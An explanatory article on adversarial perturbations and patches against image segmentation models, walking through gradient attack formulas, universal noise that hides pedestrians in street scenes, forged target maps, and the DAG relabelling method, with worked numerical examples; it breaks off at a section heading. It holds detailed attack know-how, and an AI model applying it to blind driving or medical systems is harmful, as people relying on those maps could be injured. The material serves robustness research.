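# Adversarial noise and patches against image segmentation models, with satellite and medical imagery

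## What does a segmentation model do, and what can an attacker make it do?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as building, road or tumour, to every pixel of an image. The result is a map the same size as the image, in which each class has its own colour. Mapmakers use segmentation models to trace roads and buildings in satellite images, and doctors and biologists use them to outline organs, lesions and cells. Neural networks now do most segmentation. An attacker who can calculate how a network responds to each pixel can alter the image so that the map comes out wrong. The alteration may be noise spread over the whole image, usually too faint for a person to notice (an *adversarial perturbation*), or a visible pattern in one small region (an *adversarial patch*).

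Research on these attacks began with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a 512 by 512 image gets 262,144 labels. An attacker may want to change a few hundred of them and leave the rest unchanged.

### From picture to map

Segmentation networks descend from classifiers. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) showed how to convert a classifier into a segmentation network. A convolutional classifier passes the image through a stack of layers, each computing its values from small windows of the layer below. The grid of values shrinks along the way, so late layers hold little detail but much information about what is present. The last layers of a classifier discard position altogether. Long and colleagues rewrote those layers as convolutions, so that the network, now a fully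 convolutional network (FCN), outputs a coarse grid of class scores, with one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction. Further layers enlarge this grid to the size of the image, and "skip" links add predictions from earlier, finer layers to sharpen the outlines. The shrinking half of such a network is called the encoder and the enlarging half the decoder.

Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, made the encoder and decoder nearly symmetrical and copied the encoder's values to the decoder at each level. They built the network for microscopy, where labelled images are scarce, and their training set for nerve tissue had 30 images. The design spread quickly. The survey *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020) lists a U-Net variant that extracts roads and a related network, V-Net, that segments the prostate in three-dimensional MRI scans, so mapping and medicine use closely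 related models.

At its final layer the network has one score per class for every pixel. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the pixel takes the label with the highest. The error at one pixel, its *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. For the whole picture, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, average the loss over all N pixels:

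J(x, y) = (1/N) · Σᵢ −log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Here x is the image, y the map of correct labels, and pᵢ(yᵢ) the probability of the correct label at pixel i.

Each pixel is thus a small classification problem, but these problems are not independent. The *receptive field* of a pixel's label is the part of the input image that can influence it. In the FCN that Long and colleagues built on VGG16, a widely used classifier, it is a square 404 pixels wide. Pixels outside the square have no effect on the label. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that influence inside the square is very uneven, because central pixels have many more paths through the layers to the output than pixels near the edge. In many networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and only a fraction of the square has much effect on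 the label.

The receptive fields of neighbouring labels overlap almost completely, so an attacker can disturb many labels by altering one pixel. But as Metzen and colleagues point out, the overlap also prevents the attacker from choosing the noise for one label independently of the others.

### Which way to push each pixel

Luo and colleagues measured the influence of an input value with a derivative, which is how much an output changes when that value changes slightly. An attacker uses the same kind of derivative, but of the loss instead of the output.

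Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and computes the gradient with respect to the image, which gives one number for each colour value of each pixel. If the number is positive, raising that value would increase the loss, and if it is negative, lowering the value would. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, produces all of these numbers in one backward pass. Since the loss is an average over pixels, its gradient is the average of the gradients of the individual pixels' losses. These gradients can conflict, because brightening one spot may push a label on the left towards error and a label on the right away from it. The attacker then brightens or darkens the spot according to the average.

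Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

∇ₓ J is the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps the sign of each number in the gradient and discards its size, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. This ε is the *noise budget*, the largest change the attacker allows to any value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attack takes a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is meant to be fast, not to find the smallest noise that would work.

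Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes matter because their effects add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average size m, then changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε. In the 404-pixel square, n is about 490,000 (404 × 404 pixels with three colours each). Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all the weights were equal in size, its typical effect would be about 700 times smaller, 700 being the square root of 490,000. That figure is only an illustration, because real networks are not simple sums and the bell curve means that the weights are far from equal. But it helps show why a model that works on grainy pictures can fail under much fainter calculated noise.

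A single step also assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole distance, which is seldom true of a deep network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one:

xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)) )

They set the step α to 1. The clip operation moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a value that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and one that began at 3 cannot fall below 0. At this budget, their rule gives ten steps. They tested the single-step and iterated forms on a classifier, using 50,000 everyday photographs. The single step halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, and the iterated form reduced it further when ε was below 48.

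*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) applied the same formulas to segmentation of street scenes and everyday photographs, again as noise over the whole image. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is closely related to the iterated form but adds some random noise. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the benchmark attacks for assessing a model's robustness.

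To steer the output towards a particular mistake, the attacker replaces y in the formulas with the desired false map and subtracts the step instead of adding it. This lowers the loss measured against the false map, so the output moves towards that map.

### Noise everywhere or a patch in one place

The budget ε limits how much each value may change but not where, whereas a patch can change pixels by any amount within one region. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) filled that region with whatever colours worked best and left all other pixels untouched. They optimised the pattern over many photographs and over random positions, sizes and rotations, a technique called *expectation over transformation* (EOT), so that it would work in scenes outside the training set. In one demonstration, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. After the team placed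 a printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence.

An attacker can put a patch into the scene itself, whereas image-wide noise normally requires access to the image. In one exception, Kurakin and colleagues photographed printouts of noisy images and found that many still misled the classifier, though the noise covered the whole printed picture.

Brown and colleagues tested only classifiers. They expected a segmentation model to label a toaster patch as a toaster and leave the labels in the rest of the image unchanged. That expectation is doubtful because each pixel's label also depends on the surrounding pixels in its receptive field. *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses this dependence to explain why its own attacks did well on segmentation.

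Neither constraint measures visibility directly. Arnab and colleagues tried budgets from 0.25 to 32. They judged the noise visible from about 4 and conspicuous at 32. Kurakin and colleagues, using different photographs, thought viewers would see noise of up to 16 as slight graininess, if they noticed it at all.

The word "patch" can be confusing because writers use it for faint noise as well as for visible patterns. *IAP* (2025) presents an "invisible" adversarial patch, which stays inside a region and is also hard to see. Brown and colleagues also tried disguising patches by keeping them within ε of a chosen picture. Ronneberger and colleagues use "patch" to mean a crop of the image, with no attack involved. It is safest to check whether the attack in a published result limited the place of the change, its size, or both.

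### Five goals

Attackers can want quite different things from the same model. The cases in this table are hypothetical.

| Goal | On a satellite image | On a medical image |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | A warehouse gets the label of the bare ground around it | A tumour gets the label of healthy tissue |
| Add an object | Buildings appear on an empty field | A lesion appears in a healthy liver |
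| Relabel an object | A runway becomes a road | A tumour becomes a cyst |
| Replace the whole map | Today's picture of a port yields last month's map | A scan yields the map of another patient |
| Degrade the map generally | Wrong labels spread across a town | Organ outlines fray and stray spots appear |

In 2017, Fischer and colleagues published one of the first attacks on segmentation, which used noise across the whole image to hide objects in street scenes. More recently, *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) uses an attack that changes every pixel labelled "car" to its nearest neighbouring class. An attacker could also replace the whole map. Metzen and colleagues imagine a fixed surveillance camera whose model keeps producing the map of the empty scene while burglars rob a jewellery shop.

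*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) calls hiding an object object-to-background, adding one background-to-object, and relabelling one object-to-object. The paper covers backdoors, which are weaknesses that an attacker plants during training. FGSM and related methods instead attack a finished model, but the resulting false maps are of the same kinds. The paper also includes a background-to-background case, such as changing a pavement to a drivable road. Much satellite mapping would belong in this category, since forest, water and farmland are regions without separate objects.

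Degrading the map is an *untargeted* attack, in which any wrong output will do. An attacker with one of the other goals normally runs a *targeted* attack and chooses a *target map* in advance, which is the false segmentation they want the model to produce. The target map can differ only slightly from the correct one. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, mentions attacks that only move the boundary of a segment to a chosen wrong shape. In a scan, a tumour with a slightly shrunken outline might be harder to catch than a missing one. Papers use the two terms slightly inconsistently. Metzen and colleagues call FGSM "targeted" and then describe an untargeted method. Arnab and colleagues include attacks that steer pixels towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. These attacks are targeted in form, but they score the result as general damage.

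### What the attacker knows

Every formula above uses the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker knows the weights and *black-box* if not. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines these terms slightly differently, by how much the attacker knows about the whole system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and the architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

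Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to attack a model without access to its weights. The attacker can query the model many times and estimate the gradient from its outputs, or compute the noise on a substitute model and hope for *transfer*, meaning that the noise also works on the target. NIST concedes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and justifies them mainly as a worst-case test. A successful white-box attack shows that a damaging input exists within the chosen limits, but not whether an outsider could find it.

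### How to measure the damage

The most obvious score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, but it can be misleading. Suppose a model perfectly labels a satellite tile of 100 by 100 pixels, in which the only object is a building that covers 400 pixels. If an attack then makes the model label the whole building as background, the other 9,600 pixels are still correct, so pixel accuracy is 96% even though the model has missed the only object in the image.

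*Intersection over union* (IoU) shows the loss. For one class, it is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The building's overlap is now zero, so its IoU is 0. The background's IoU is 9,600 divided by 10,000, or 96%, because the prediction labels the entire tile as background. The *mean IoU* (mIoU), the average over the classes, is 48%. Medical researchers usually prefer the *Dice score*, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. The table also includes a second attack, which hides only half of the building in the same tile.

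| Measure | Half the building hidden | Whole building hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 98% | 96% |
| Building IoU | 50% | 0% |
| Background IoU | 98% | 96% |
| mIoU | 74% | 48% |
| Building Dice | 67% | 0% |

Dice is higher than IoU for the same pair of regions, except at 0% and 100%, where the two are equal. A Dice score of 67% on a scan therefore describes the same degree of overlap as an IoU of 50% on a satellite tile.

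The mIoU can also hide serious damage. With two classes, losing one lowers the score by about half. But Cityscapes, the street-scene benchmark that Arnab and colleagues used, has 19 classes, so an attack that erased only the pedestrians could directly lower the mIoU by at most 5.3 points, plus a little for the classes that absorb their pixels. Errors in fine outlines also have little effect on the score. Long and colleagues shrank the correct maps of everyday photographs by a factor of eight and enlarged them again, and the blurred maps still scored 96.4%. An attack that removes the edge of a tumour could therefore barely change the mIoU.

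A low IoU also doesn't show that a targeted attack has worked, because it measures only how closely the output matches the ground truth. The test for that is to compare the output with the target map. In the hidden-building example, the target map is all background, and the output matches it on all 10,000 pixels.

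## How can noise hide an object while the rest of the map stays the same?

An attacker can hide the pedestrians in a street scene and limit changes to the rest of the map by setting a target label for every pixel. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) uses a target map with false labels where the pedestrians are and the model's existing labels everywhere else. The attack reduces all errors against this map, including both remaining pedestrians and changes to the background. This avoids most of the damage that the noise would do to nearby labels if the attack targeted only the pedestrian pixels, since the receptive fields of neighbouring pixels overlap.

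### Drawing the target map

The attack starts from the model's own prediction for the clean image, not the correct map that Cityscapes supplies, because Fischer and colleagues wanted to alter what the model outputs. In a follow-up from the same year, the same four researchers (Metzen and colleagues) add the practical reason that an attacker can run the model on a new image but cannot look up its correct labels.

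The attacker takes each pixel that the model assigns to the class to be hidden and gives it the label of the nearest pixel of any other class, measured in a straight line. All other pixels keep their predicted labels. In the small map below, B stands for building, C for car, S for pavement and P for the person to be hidden.

| Row | Model's prediction | Target map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B B B B B B | B B B B B B |
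| 2 | B B P P B B | B B B B B B |
| 3 | B B P P C C | B B B C C C |
| 4 | S S P P S S | S S S S S S |
| 5 | S S S S S S | S S S S S S |

Both person pixels in row 2 touch building pixels and become building. In row 3, the left one touches the building and becomes building, while the right one touches the car and becomes car, making the car one pixel larger. Those in row 4 become pavement. Six labels change and 24 stay the same. The result looks like an ordinary street with nobody in it, although the rule uses no information about what is really behind the person.

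Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, named this rule the dynamic nearest neighbour method. They pointed out that it suits a moving camera, because each false map follows the real prediction for its frame and the sequence therefore changes as smoothly as the real maps would. They also tested it on ICNet, a network fast enough for video, with noise of ε = 10 over the whole image. They removed the pedestrians from one Cityscapes street scene and the cars from another, and judged that the other classes remained completely intact. These two examples do not show how often the attack would work this well.

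### Moving the noise towards the target

With the target map fixed, Fischer and colleagues used the iterated method of Kurakin and colleagues. If ξ is the noise and t the target map, the attack is

ξ₀ = 0

ξₙ₊₁ = clip( ξₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(x + ξₙ, t)) )

J is now the loss measured against the target map. Fischer and colleagues kept the step size of 1 and the original rule for the number of steps, which is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 10 this gives 12.5, which Bär and colleagues, using the same rule, round down to 12. Twelve steps are enough for any value to reach the limit of 10.

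At the start, the background pixels already have their target labels, so most of them have a small loss. The pedestrian pixels have a large loss, and each affects the gradient far more than a typical background pixel. When the growing noise starts to disturb the predictions for the road or the buildings, the loss there rises, and the attack's next steps partly correct the errors, which keeps the background in place.

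### The test on street scenes

Fischer and colleagues tested the attack on FCN-8, a fully convolutional network with skip links. They trained it on Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels, and it reached a modest IoU of 55.5%. They then computed separate noise for each validation image to hide every person in it.

They scored the attack with two percentages: the share of person pixels that changed to another class, and the share of background pixels that kept their labels. If the attacked model left one P in the small map above and turned one pavement pixel into road, the scores would be 5 out of 6, or 83%, and 23 out of 24, or 96%. A person pixel counts as hidden whichever other class it changes to, so labelling a person as sky raises the first score as much as labelling them as the wall behind them.

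At ε of about 10, the attack hid over 85% of person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background, with noise that was hard to see. The background figure can mislead because the background is so much larger than the people. Suppose persons cover 1% of an image, or about 5,200 of its 524,288 pixels. Hiding 85% of them changes about 4,500 labels, while losing 3% of the background changes about 15,600. The attack could thus change more background labels than person labels and still preserve 97% of the background. Those background changes would be harder to notice along the outlines of buildings, where they look like ordinary model error, than as a hole in the road.

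To test where the noise has to be, Fischer and colleagues also took the finished noise, deleted it everywhere except on the pixels that the model had labelled as persons, and ran the model again. In their example, most of the person pixels stayed hidden. Across the validation images, the background labels stayed mostly the same even at small ε. Fewer person pixels disappeared at small ε, but more disappeared as ε grew. They concluded that the noise on the people matters most.

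This was a step towards local attacks, since it showed that an attacker need not alter the whole image. The test probably understates the effect of noise on the persons alone, because Fischer and colleagues did not recompute the pattern after cutting it out. The experiment still differs from a patch attack, because the noise stayed within ε and covered the object itself. Those were also the pixels that the attack meant to relabel, so the experiment does not show that noise in one place can change labels elsewhere.

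### One pattern for every image

Noise made for one image is useless against a live camera unless the attacker can compute it as fast as the camera takes pictures. For each image, the attacker must obtain the image, get a prediction, create a target map and run a dozen backward passes. Bär and colleagues give the example of a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to produce the noise in a single pass. The faster of their two designs still took 133 milliseconds per street scene on a graphics card of the time.

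Metzen and colleagues did all the computing in advance by looking for a *universal perturbation*, one noise pattern that works on many images, including unseen ones. The attacker then only has to add it to each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found universal patterns for image classifiers, but their method could not control which wrong answer the classifier gave. It was unclear whether a targeted pattern existed for segmentation, since a single pattern would have to control hundreds of thousands of overlapping decisions in every image.

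The method extends the one for single images. Each of the m training images xₖ gets its own target map tₖ from the nearest-neighbour rule, and the attacker averages the gradients:

Ξₙ₊₁ = clip( Ξₙ − α · sign( (1/m) · Σₖ ∇ₓ J(xₖ + Ξₙ, tₖ) ) )

Ξ is the shared noise. Metzen and colleagues again used a step size of 1, but took 60 steps. Most of their tests used ε = 10, which they considered perceptible only on closer inspection. To hide pedestrians, they used the roughly 1,700 Cityscapes training images that contain them. The target maps come from the model's predictions rather than hand-drawn labels, so an attacker could in principle use any number of unlabelled street photographs.

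Universal noise is more limited than noise made for a single image, because the same position may show a wall in one image and a coat in the next. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) compared the two on a street scene. The noise made for that image added structure from the target map and weakened real edges, such as those of the windowsills. Universal noise cannot erase edges whose positions are unknown in advance, so it can only add structure, and in this example it added more than the single-image noise did.

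Overfitting is another problem. At 1024 by 512 pixels with three colours, the noise has about 1.57 million adjustable values, enough to fit the peculiarities of 1,700 training images and fail on new ones. Metzen and colleagues therefore halved the number of values by computing a tile of 512 by 512 pixels and repeating it side by side. They averaged the gradient over both copies as well as over the images, so the same pattern had to work in both halves of the frame.

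They varied the tile size and used between 100 and 1,700 training images. In every combination, the attack hid nearly all the pedestrian pixels in the training images. More training data and smaller tiles both helped hide pedestrians in new images, so the failures on new images came mostly from overfitting. But smaller tiles also preserved less of the background, so the 512-pixel tile was a compromise.

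### Pixels that compete

When the gradients of two pixels conflict, a change to the noise that moves one pixel toward its desired label can move the other away from its own. The usual loss makes this worse because it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident about pixels that already have the desired label.

When an attack sums the loss over all pixels, the background can outweigh the object to be hidden. With the softmax loss, the gradient on a pixel's target score has a magnitude of 1 − p, where p is the current probability of the target label. Suppose an image has 900 background pixels with p = 0.8 and 100 pedestrian pixels with p = 0.1. The gradient magnitudes add up to 180 for the background (900 × 0.2) and 90 for the pedestrians (100 × 0.9). If brightening one colour value would raise the pedestrian pixels' target scores and lower the background pixels' by the same amount per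 pixel, the attack darkens that value, because the background total is larger. This slightly raises the target probability of background pixels that already had their target label, and the pedestrians stay visible.

Metzen and colleagues removed the loss of any pixel that the model already assigns its target label with confidence above τ = 0.75. In the example, the 900 background pixels then contribute nothing to the loss, so the attack brightens the value. If this lowers the confidence of a background pixel below 0.75, its loss counts again and opposes further brightening.

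They used the threshold in all their experiments, so their results do not show how much it helps. It may matter little for some goals. Mummadi and colleagues repeated one of the attacks, which steers every image to the same fixed map, without the threshold and needed about as much noise as the original. The model's confidence in its original prediction also matters. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) found that attacking pixels with a confidence of 1 has almost no effect, while pixels near outlines and in complex textures are easier to change. If this also holds for targeted attacks, the middle of a large, clearly visible pedestrian would be harder to hide than the edges.

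### What it costs to hide more

The threshold does not settle how much a hidden pedestrian pixel is worth compared with a preserved background pixel. Metzen and colleagues controlled this with a weight ω:

J_ω = (1/N) · [ ω · (sum of losses over pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) · (sum of losses over background pixels) ]

At ω = 1 the attack ignores the background, and at ω = 0 it only preserves the background. At ω = 0.5 the formula is half the ordinary loss. Halving the loss doesn't change the sign of any gradient value, so every step stays the same. The table shows the effect on new Cityscapes images with universal noise of ε = 10. Its second column shows how many times more one pedestrian pixel counts than one background pixel.

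| ω | Relative weight | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 92% | 86% |

The weights look extreme because pedestrians take up so little of the image. If they cover 1% of it, there are 99 background pixels for each pedestrian pixel, and a weight of 0.99 on the pedestrian pixels only gives the two groups equal total weight. Without weighting, the background dominates and most pedestrian pixels are still labeled as pedestrians.

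As the noise hides more of the pedestrians, hiding each additional pixel changes more of the background. Going from no weighting to 0.9 hides another 29% of pedestrian pixels and changes the labels of another 2% of the background. The last step, from 0.999 to 0.9999, hides another 4% and changes another 3%. In an image where pedestrians cover 1% of the pixels, that step would hide about 200 more pixels and change the labels of about 15,600 others. Metzen and colleagues still chose 0.9999 for their main result, which hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the background. An attacker who cared more about going unnoticed might stop at 0.9 or 0.99.

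Preserving 86% of the background still leaves a lot of visible damage. In the same hypothetical image, hiding about 4,800 pedestrian pixels would leave about 73,000 background pixels with the wrong label. Metzen and colleagues admit that the map looks patchy and would probably raise suspicion if a person examined it closely. Their abstract describes the rest of the map as "mostly unchanged", which is fair only if "mostly" allows for this many errors.

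A larger noise budget only partly solves the problem. The next table gives the paper's results for hiding pedestrians and for producing the fixed map described below, again with universal noise on Cityscapes.

| ε | Pedestrian pixels hidden, training images | Pedestrian pixels hidden, new images | Background preserved, new images | Agreement with fixed map, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 34% | 94% | 60.9% |
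| 5 | 93% | 81% | 85% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 92% | 86% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 93% | 87% | 96.3% |

At ε = 2, the noise is too weak to hide most pedestrians even in the images used to compute it, and the background stays intact mainly because the noise changes so little of the map. At ε = 10, the noise hides every pedestrian in those images, and the 8% it fails to hide in new images is due to overfitting. Doubling ε to 20 adds only 1% to each score.

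For comparison, Metzen and colleagues also computed noise separately for each image, and this hid the object and preserved the rest of the map almost perfectly. The drop in preserved background from over 97% in the first paper to 86% in the second is therefore mostly due to using the same noise for every image, though the two experiments also differed in the training of the network, the number of steps and the weighting.

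### The same false map for every street

Metzen and colleagues also tried a false map that didn't have to resemble the scene. They chose the correct map of one street in Mönchengladbach and computed a single pattern meant to make the model output this map for any image. They used all 2,975 training images, without weighting or tiles. At ε = 10, the output matched the chosen map on 91.0% of pixels for new images and 92.7% for training images, so there was little overfitting. They suggest that the large number of images and the single, consistent target prevented it.

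Some of that agreement existed before the attack, because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Maag and Fischer (Asja Fischer, not the Volker Fischer of the 2017 attack) repeated the attack on Cityscapes with a budget of 25.5 in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023). Only about half of the pixels ended up wrong, which they thought might be due to overlap between the real and chosen scenes. If the Mönchengladbach map overlaps with other streets to a similar degree, the attack added little to the agreement at ε = 2 (60.9%) but a lot at ε = 10 (91.0%), where most of the pixels that didn't already match had to change.

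The noise looks like the map it produces. Where the target map has buildings or fences, the noise consists mostly of horizontal and vertical edges. When Metzen and colleagues gave the model the noise without a photograph, the output strongly resembled the target map. They suspect that the attack exploits a good model's ability to recognise a building in fog as well as in sunlight. Such a model responds to faint structure almost as strongly as to bold structure, so faint false edges can outweigh the real ones.

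Other groups used the same fixed map to measure how much less effective an attack is when it uses one noise pattern for every image. Poursaeed and colleagues reached 92.1% agreement with universal noise at ε = 10 and 96.3% with noise made for each image, both on FCN-8. Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest budget that gave 95% agreement. Universal noise needed about 20, and their figures imply that image-specific noise needed only about 3. These are upper limits, because a better search might find weaker noise that works, but the gap is wide. Using a universal pattern lowers agreement by a few points when the budget is generous, and it is a much greater disadvantage for an attacker who wants faint noise.

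Recent papers apply universal noise to *promptable* models such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and its successors, which outline whatever object the user points to or names. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) attacked SAM2 with such noise, and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) targeted the step in which SAM3 predicts whether the named object is present. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), one universal pattern reduced mIoU from 78.42% to 3.96% for text prompts on still images in SA-CO, a benchmark for such models.

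These effects are large, but the task is easier than hiding an object while keeping the rest of a map the same. A promptable model outlines only what the user asked for, so the attacker has no surrounding map to preserve. *Vanish into Thin Air* also warns that its attack may not work on traditional models, which give every region a class label.

### Hidden from the model or from the truth?

Both 2017 papers score hiding by comparing the attacked output with the model's earlier prediction, without using the correct map. This is the right comparison for testing whether the noise changed the prediction, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how many real people the model misses.

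Suppose an image contains 1,000 pedestrian pixels. The model labels 700 of them correctly and also labels 100 pixels of a statue as pedestrian, so it predicts 800 in total. An attack that hides 92% of the prediction leaves 64 pixels, so the model now labels at most 64 of the 1,000 true pedestrian pixels correctly, compared with 700 before. The score leaves out the 300 pixels that the model missed from the start, and it counts hiding the statue as a success even though this corrects a mistake. Similarly, the background score counts a changed label as damage even if the new label is right. Such cases cannot have been rare, since the models' IoU was 55.5% and 64.8%.

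Song et al. (2026), in *SegPAR*, still compare with the model's own prediction, counting a pixel as changed when it differs from the initial output. Maag and Fischer compared with the correct map. In their version of the pedestrian attack, about 15% of all pixels were wrong, while the clean error was below 7% for every network they tested. But a total error rate, like pixel accuracy, cannot show whether the pedestrians disappeared. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, had the same problem when they used this score for five newer networks. They tested both attacks from Metzen and colleagues alongside Dense Adversary Generation, another method from 2017. The attacks that delete one class scored low because most of the map was supposed to stay the same. A fuller test would report the share of real pedestrian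 pixels that the model finds before and after the attack and, separately, the accuracy of the background.

The percentage of pixels hidden also doesn't show how many people the model misses. Hiding 92% of pedestrian pixels could mean that one person in twelve stays fully visible to the model, or that a thin outline of everyone remains. A braking system might react in either case, or in neither. Nearby pedestrians fill many more pixels than distant ones, so the percentage mostly reflects whether they are hidden.

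Neither paper tested its attack on a camera in the street. Fischer and colleagues listed the physical world among their open questions, and Metzen and colleagues stated that their method requires precise control of the digital image. Both attacks were also white-box, meaning the attacker had full knowledge of the model. *The Attack Generator* (2019) treats choosing the target map and searching for the noise as separate steps, and suggests that evolutionary or random search could replace the gradient when the attacker lacks that knowledge. Metzen and colleagues tried their finished patterns on a second street-scene collection and a second network, but only as digital files.

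A universal pattern removes one obstacle to a physical attack, because the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. Mummadi and colleagues cite work in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera adds much the same pattern to every picture. The 2017 patterns set an exact change for each pixel, of at most 10 or 20 levels. Neither paper tested whether a lens would preserve such fine differences.

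## How can an attack relabel objects or add ones that are not there?

An attacker relabels an object by giving its pixels a false class in the target map, and adds an object by doing the same to pixels that the model labels as road, wall or other surroundings. The formula that Fischer and colleagues used to hide pedestrians works with any target map, so it could in principle do both. The main early test of relabelling, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), used a different algorithm called *Dense Adversary Generation* (DAG). It was run on everyday photographs, with noise over the whole image and full knowledge of the model's weights.

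### One false class for each true class

DAG starts from the correct map of the image, whereas the hiding attacks started from the model's own prediction. For each image, the attacker randomly permutes the classes so that none maps to itself. For example, every dog pixel might get the false label "train" and every person pixel the false label "dog". All the pixels of one object therefore share a false label. If each pixel had its own random label, neighbouring pixels with nearly the same receptive field would often need contradictory changes to the image.

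The loss is the difference between two scores, added up over the pixels:

L = Σₙ [ fₙ(lₙ) − fₙ(l′ₙ) ]

Here fₙ(lₙ) is the model's score for the correct class at pixel n, before softmax, and fₙ(l′ₙ) is its score for the false class. Reducing L lowers the first and raises the second. With the usual softmax loss, a pixel influences the gradient less as its target label becomes more probable. With a plain difference of scores, the pixel's influence doesn't shrink this way, because the difference can always become more negative. DAG therefore drops pixels once the model misclassifies them, so that they don't keep shaping the noise.

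At the start of each round, the attacker runs the model and lists the pixels that still have their correct label. Xie and colleagues call these the *active* targets, and only they count towards the next change to the image:

rₘ = Σ over active pixels [ ∇ₓ fₙ(l′ₙ) − ∇ₓ fₙ(lₙ) ]

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + 0.5 · rₘ / max|rₘ|

The second line scales the change so that the colour value with the largest gradient moves by half a level and the others move in proportion, whereas FGSM moves every value by the full step. The attack stops when no active pixels remain or after 200 rounds.

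In DAG, a pixel drops out of the attack as soon as the model gives it any wrong label, even one that the permutation did not choose. It returns if a later round restores the correct label. Metzen and colleagues used a stricter confidence threshold, under which only the target label could remove a pixel from the attack. DAG is therefore untargeted in effect, although it uses chosen labels to set the direction of the perturbation.

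### Two rounds on three pixels

The table follows DAG for two rounds on three pixels, using invented scores. The permutation sends dog to train, train to person and person to dog. Each cell lists the scores for dog, train and person in that order, then the resulting label.

| Pixel | Correct label | False label | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | train | 5.0, 4.0, 1.0: dog | 4.2, 4.6, 1.1: train | 4.4, 4.5, 1.0: train |
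| B | dog | train | 7.0, 3.0, 6.0: dog | 6.4, 3.8, 6.1: dog | 5.7, 4.6, 5.9: person |
| C | person | dog | 2.0, 3.0, 6.0: person | 3.0, 3.0, 5.1: person | 4.3, 3.1, 4.0: dog |

At the start, all three pixels have their correct labels, so all three are active. Their losses are 1 for A (5.0 − 4.0), 4 for B (7.0 − 3.0) and 4 for C (6.0 − 2.0), a total of 9. The first round lowers all three differences, but only A's label changes.

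In the second round, the attacker leaves A out and adds up the gradients of B and C alone, whose combined loss is 4.7. The new noise happens to push A slightly back towards dog, since the loss no longer includes A, but A is still narrowly misclassified. C becomes dog, its target. B becomes person instead of its target, train, because its score for person was high from the start and overtook the falling score for dog before the score for train could. Since person is also wrong, B drops out too, and the attack stops because no active pixels are left.

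An effect like the one at pixel B may explain an example from Xie and colleagues. The clean map shows one dog, and the attacked map shows a region labeled "train" and a region labeled "person" in its place.

### The results on everyday photographs

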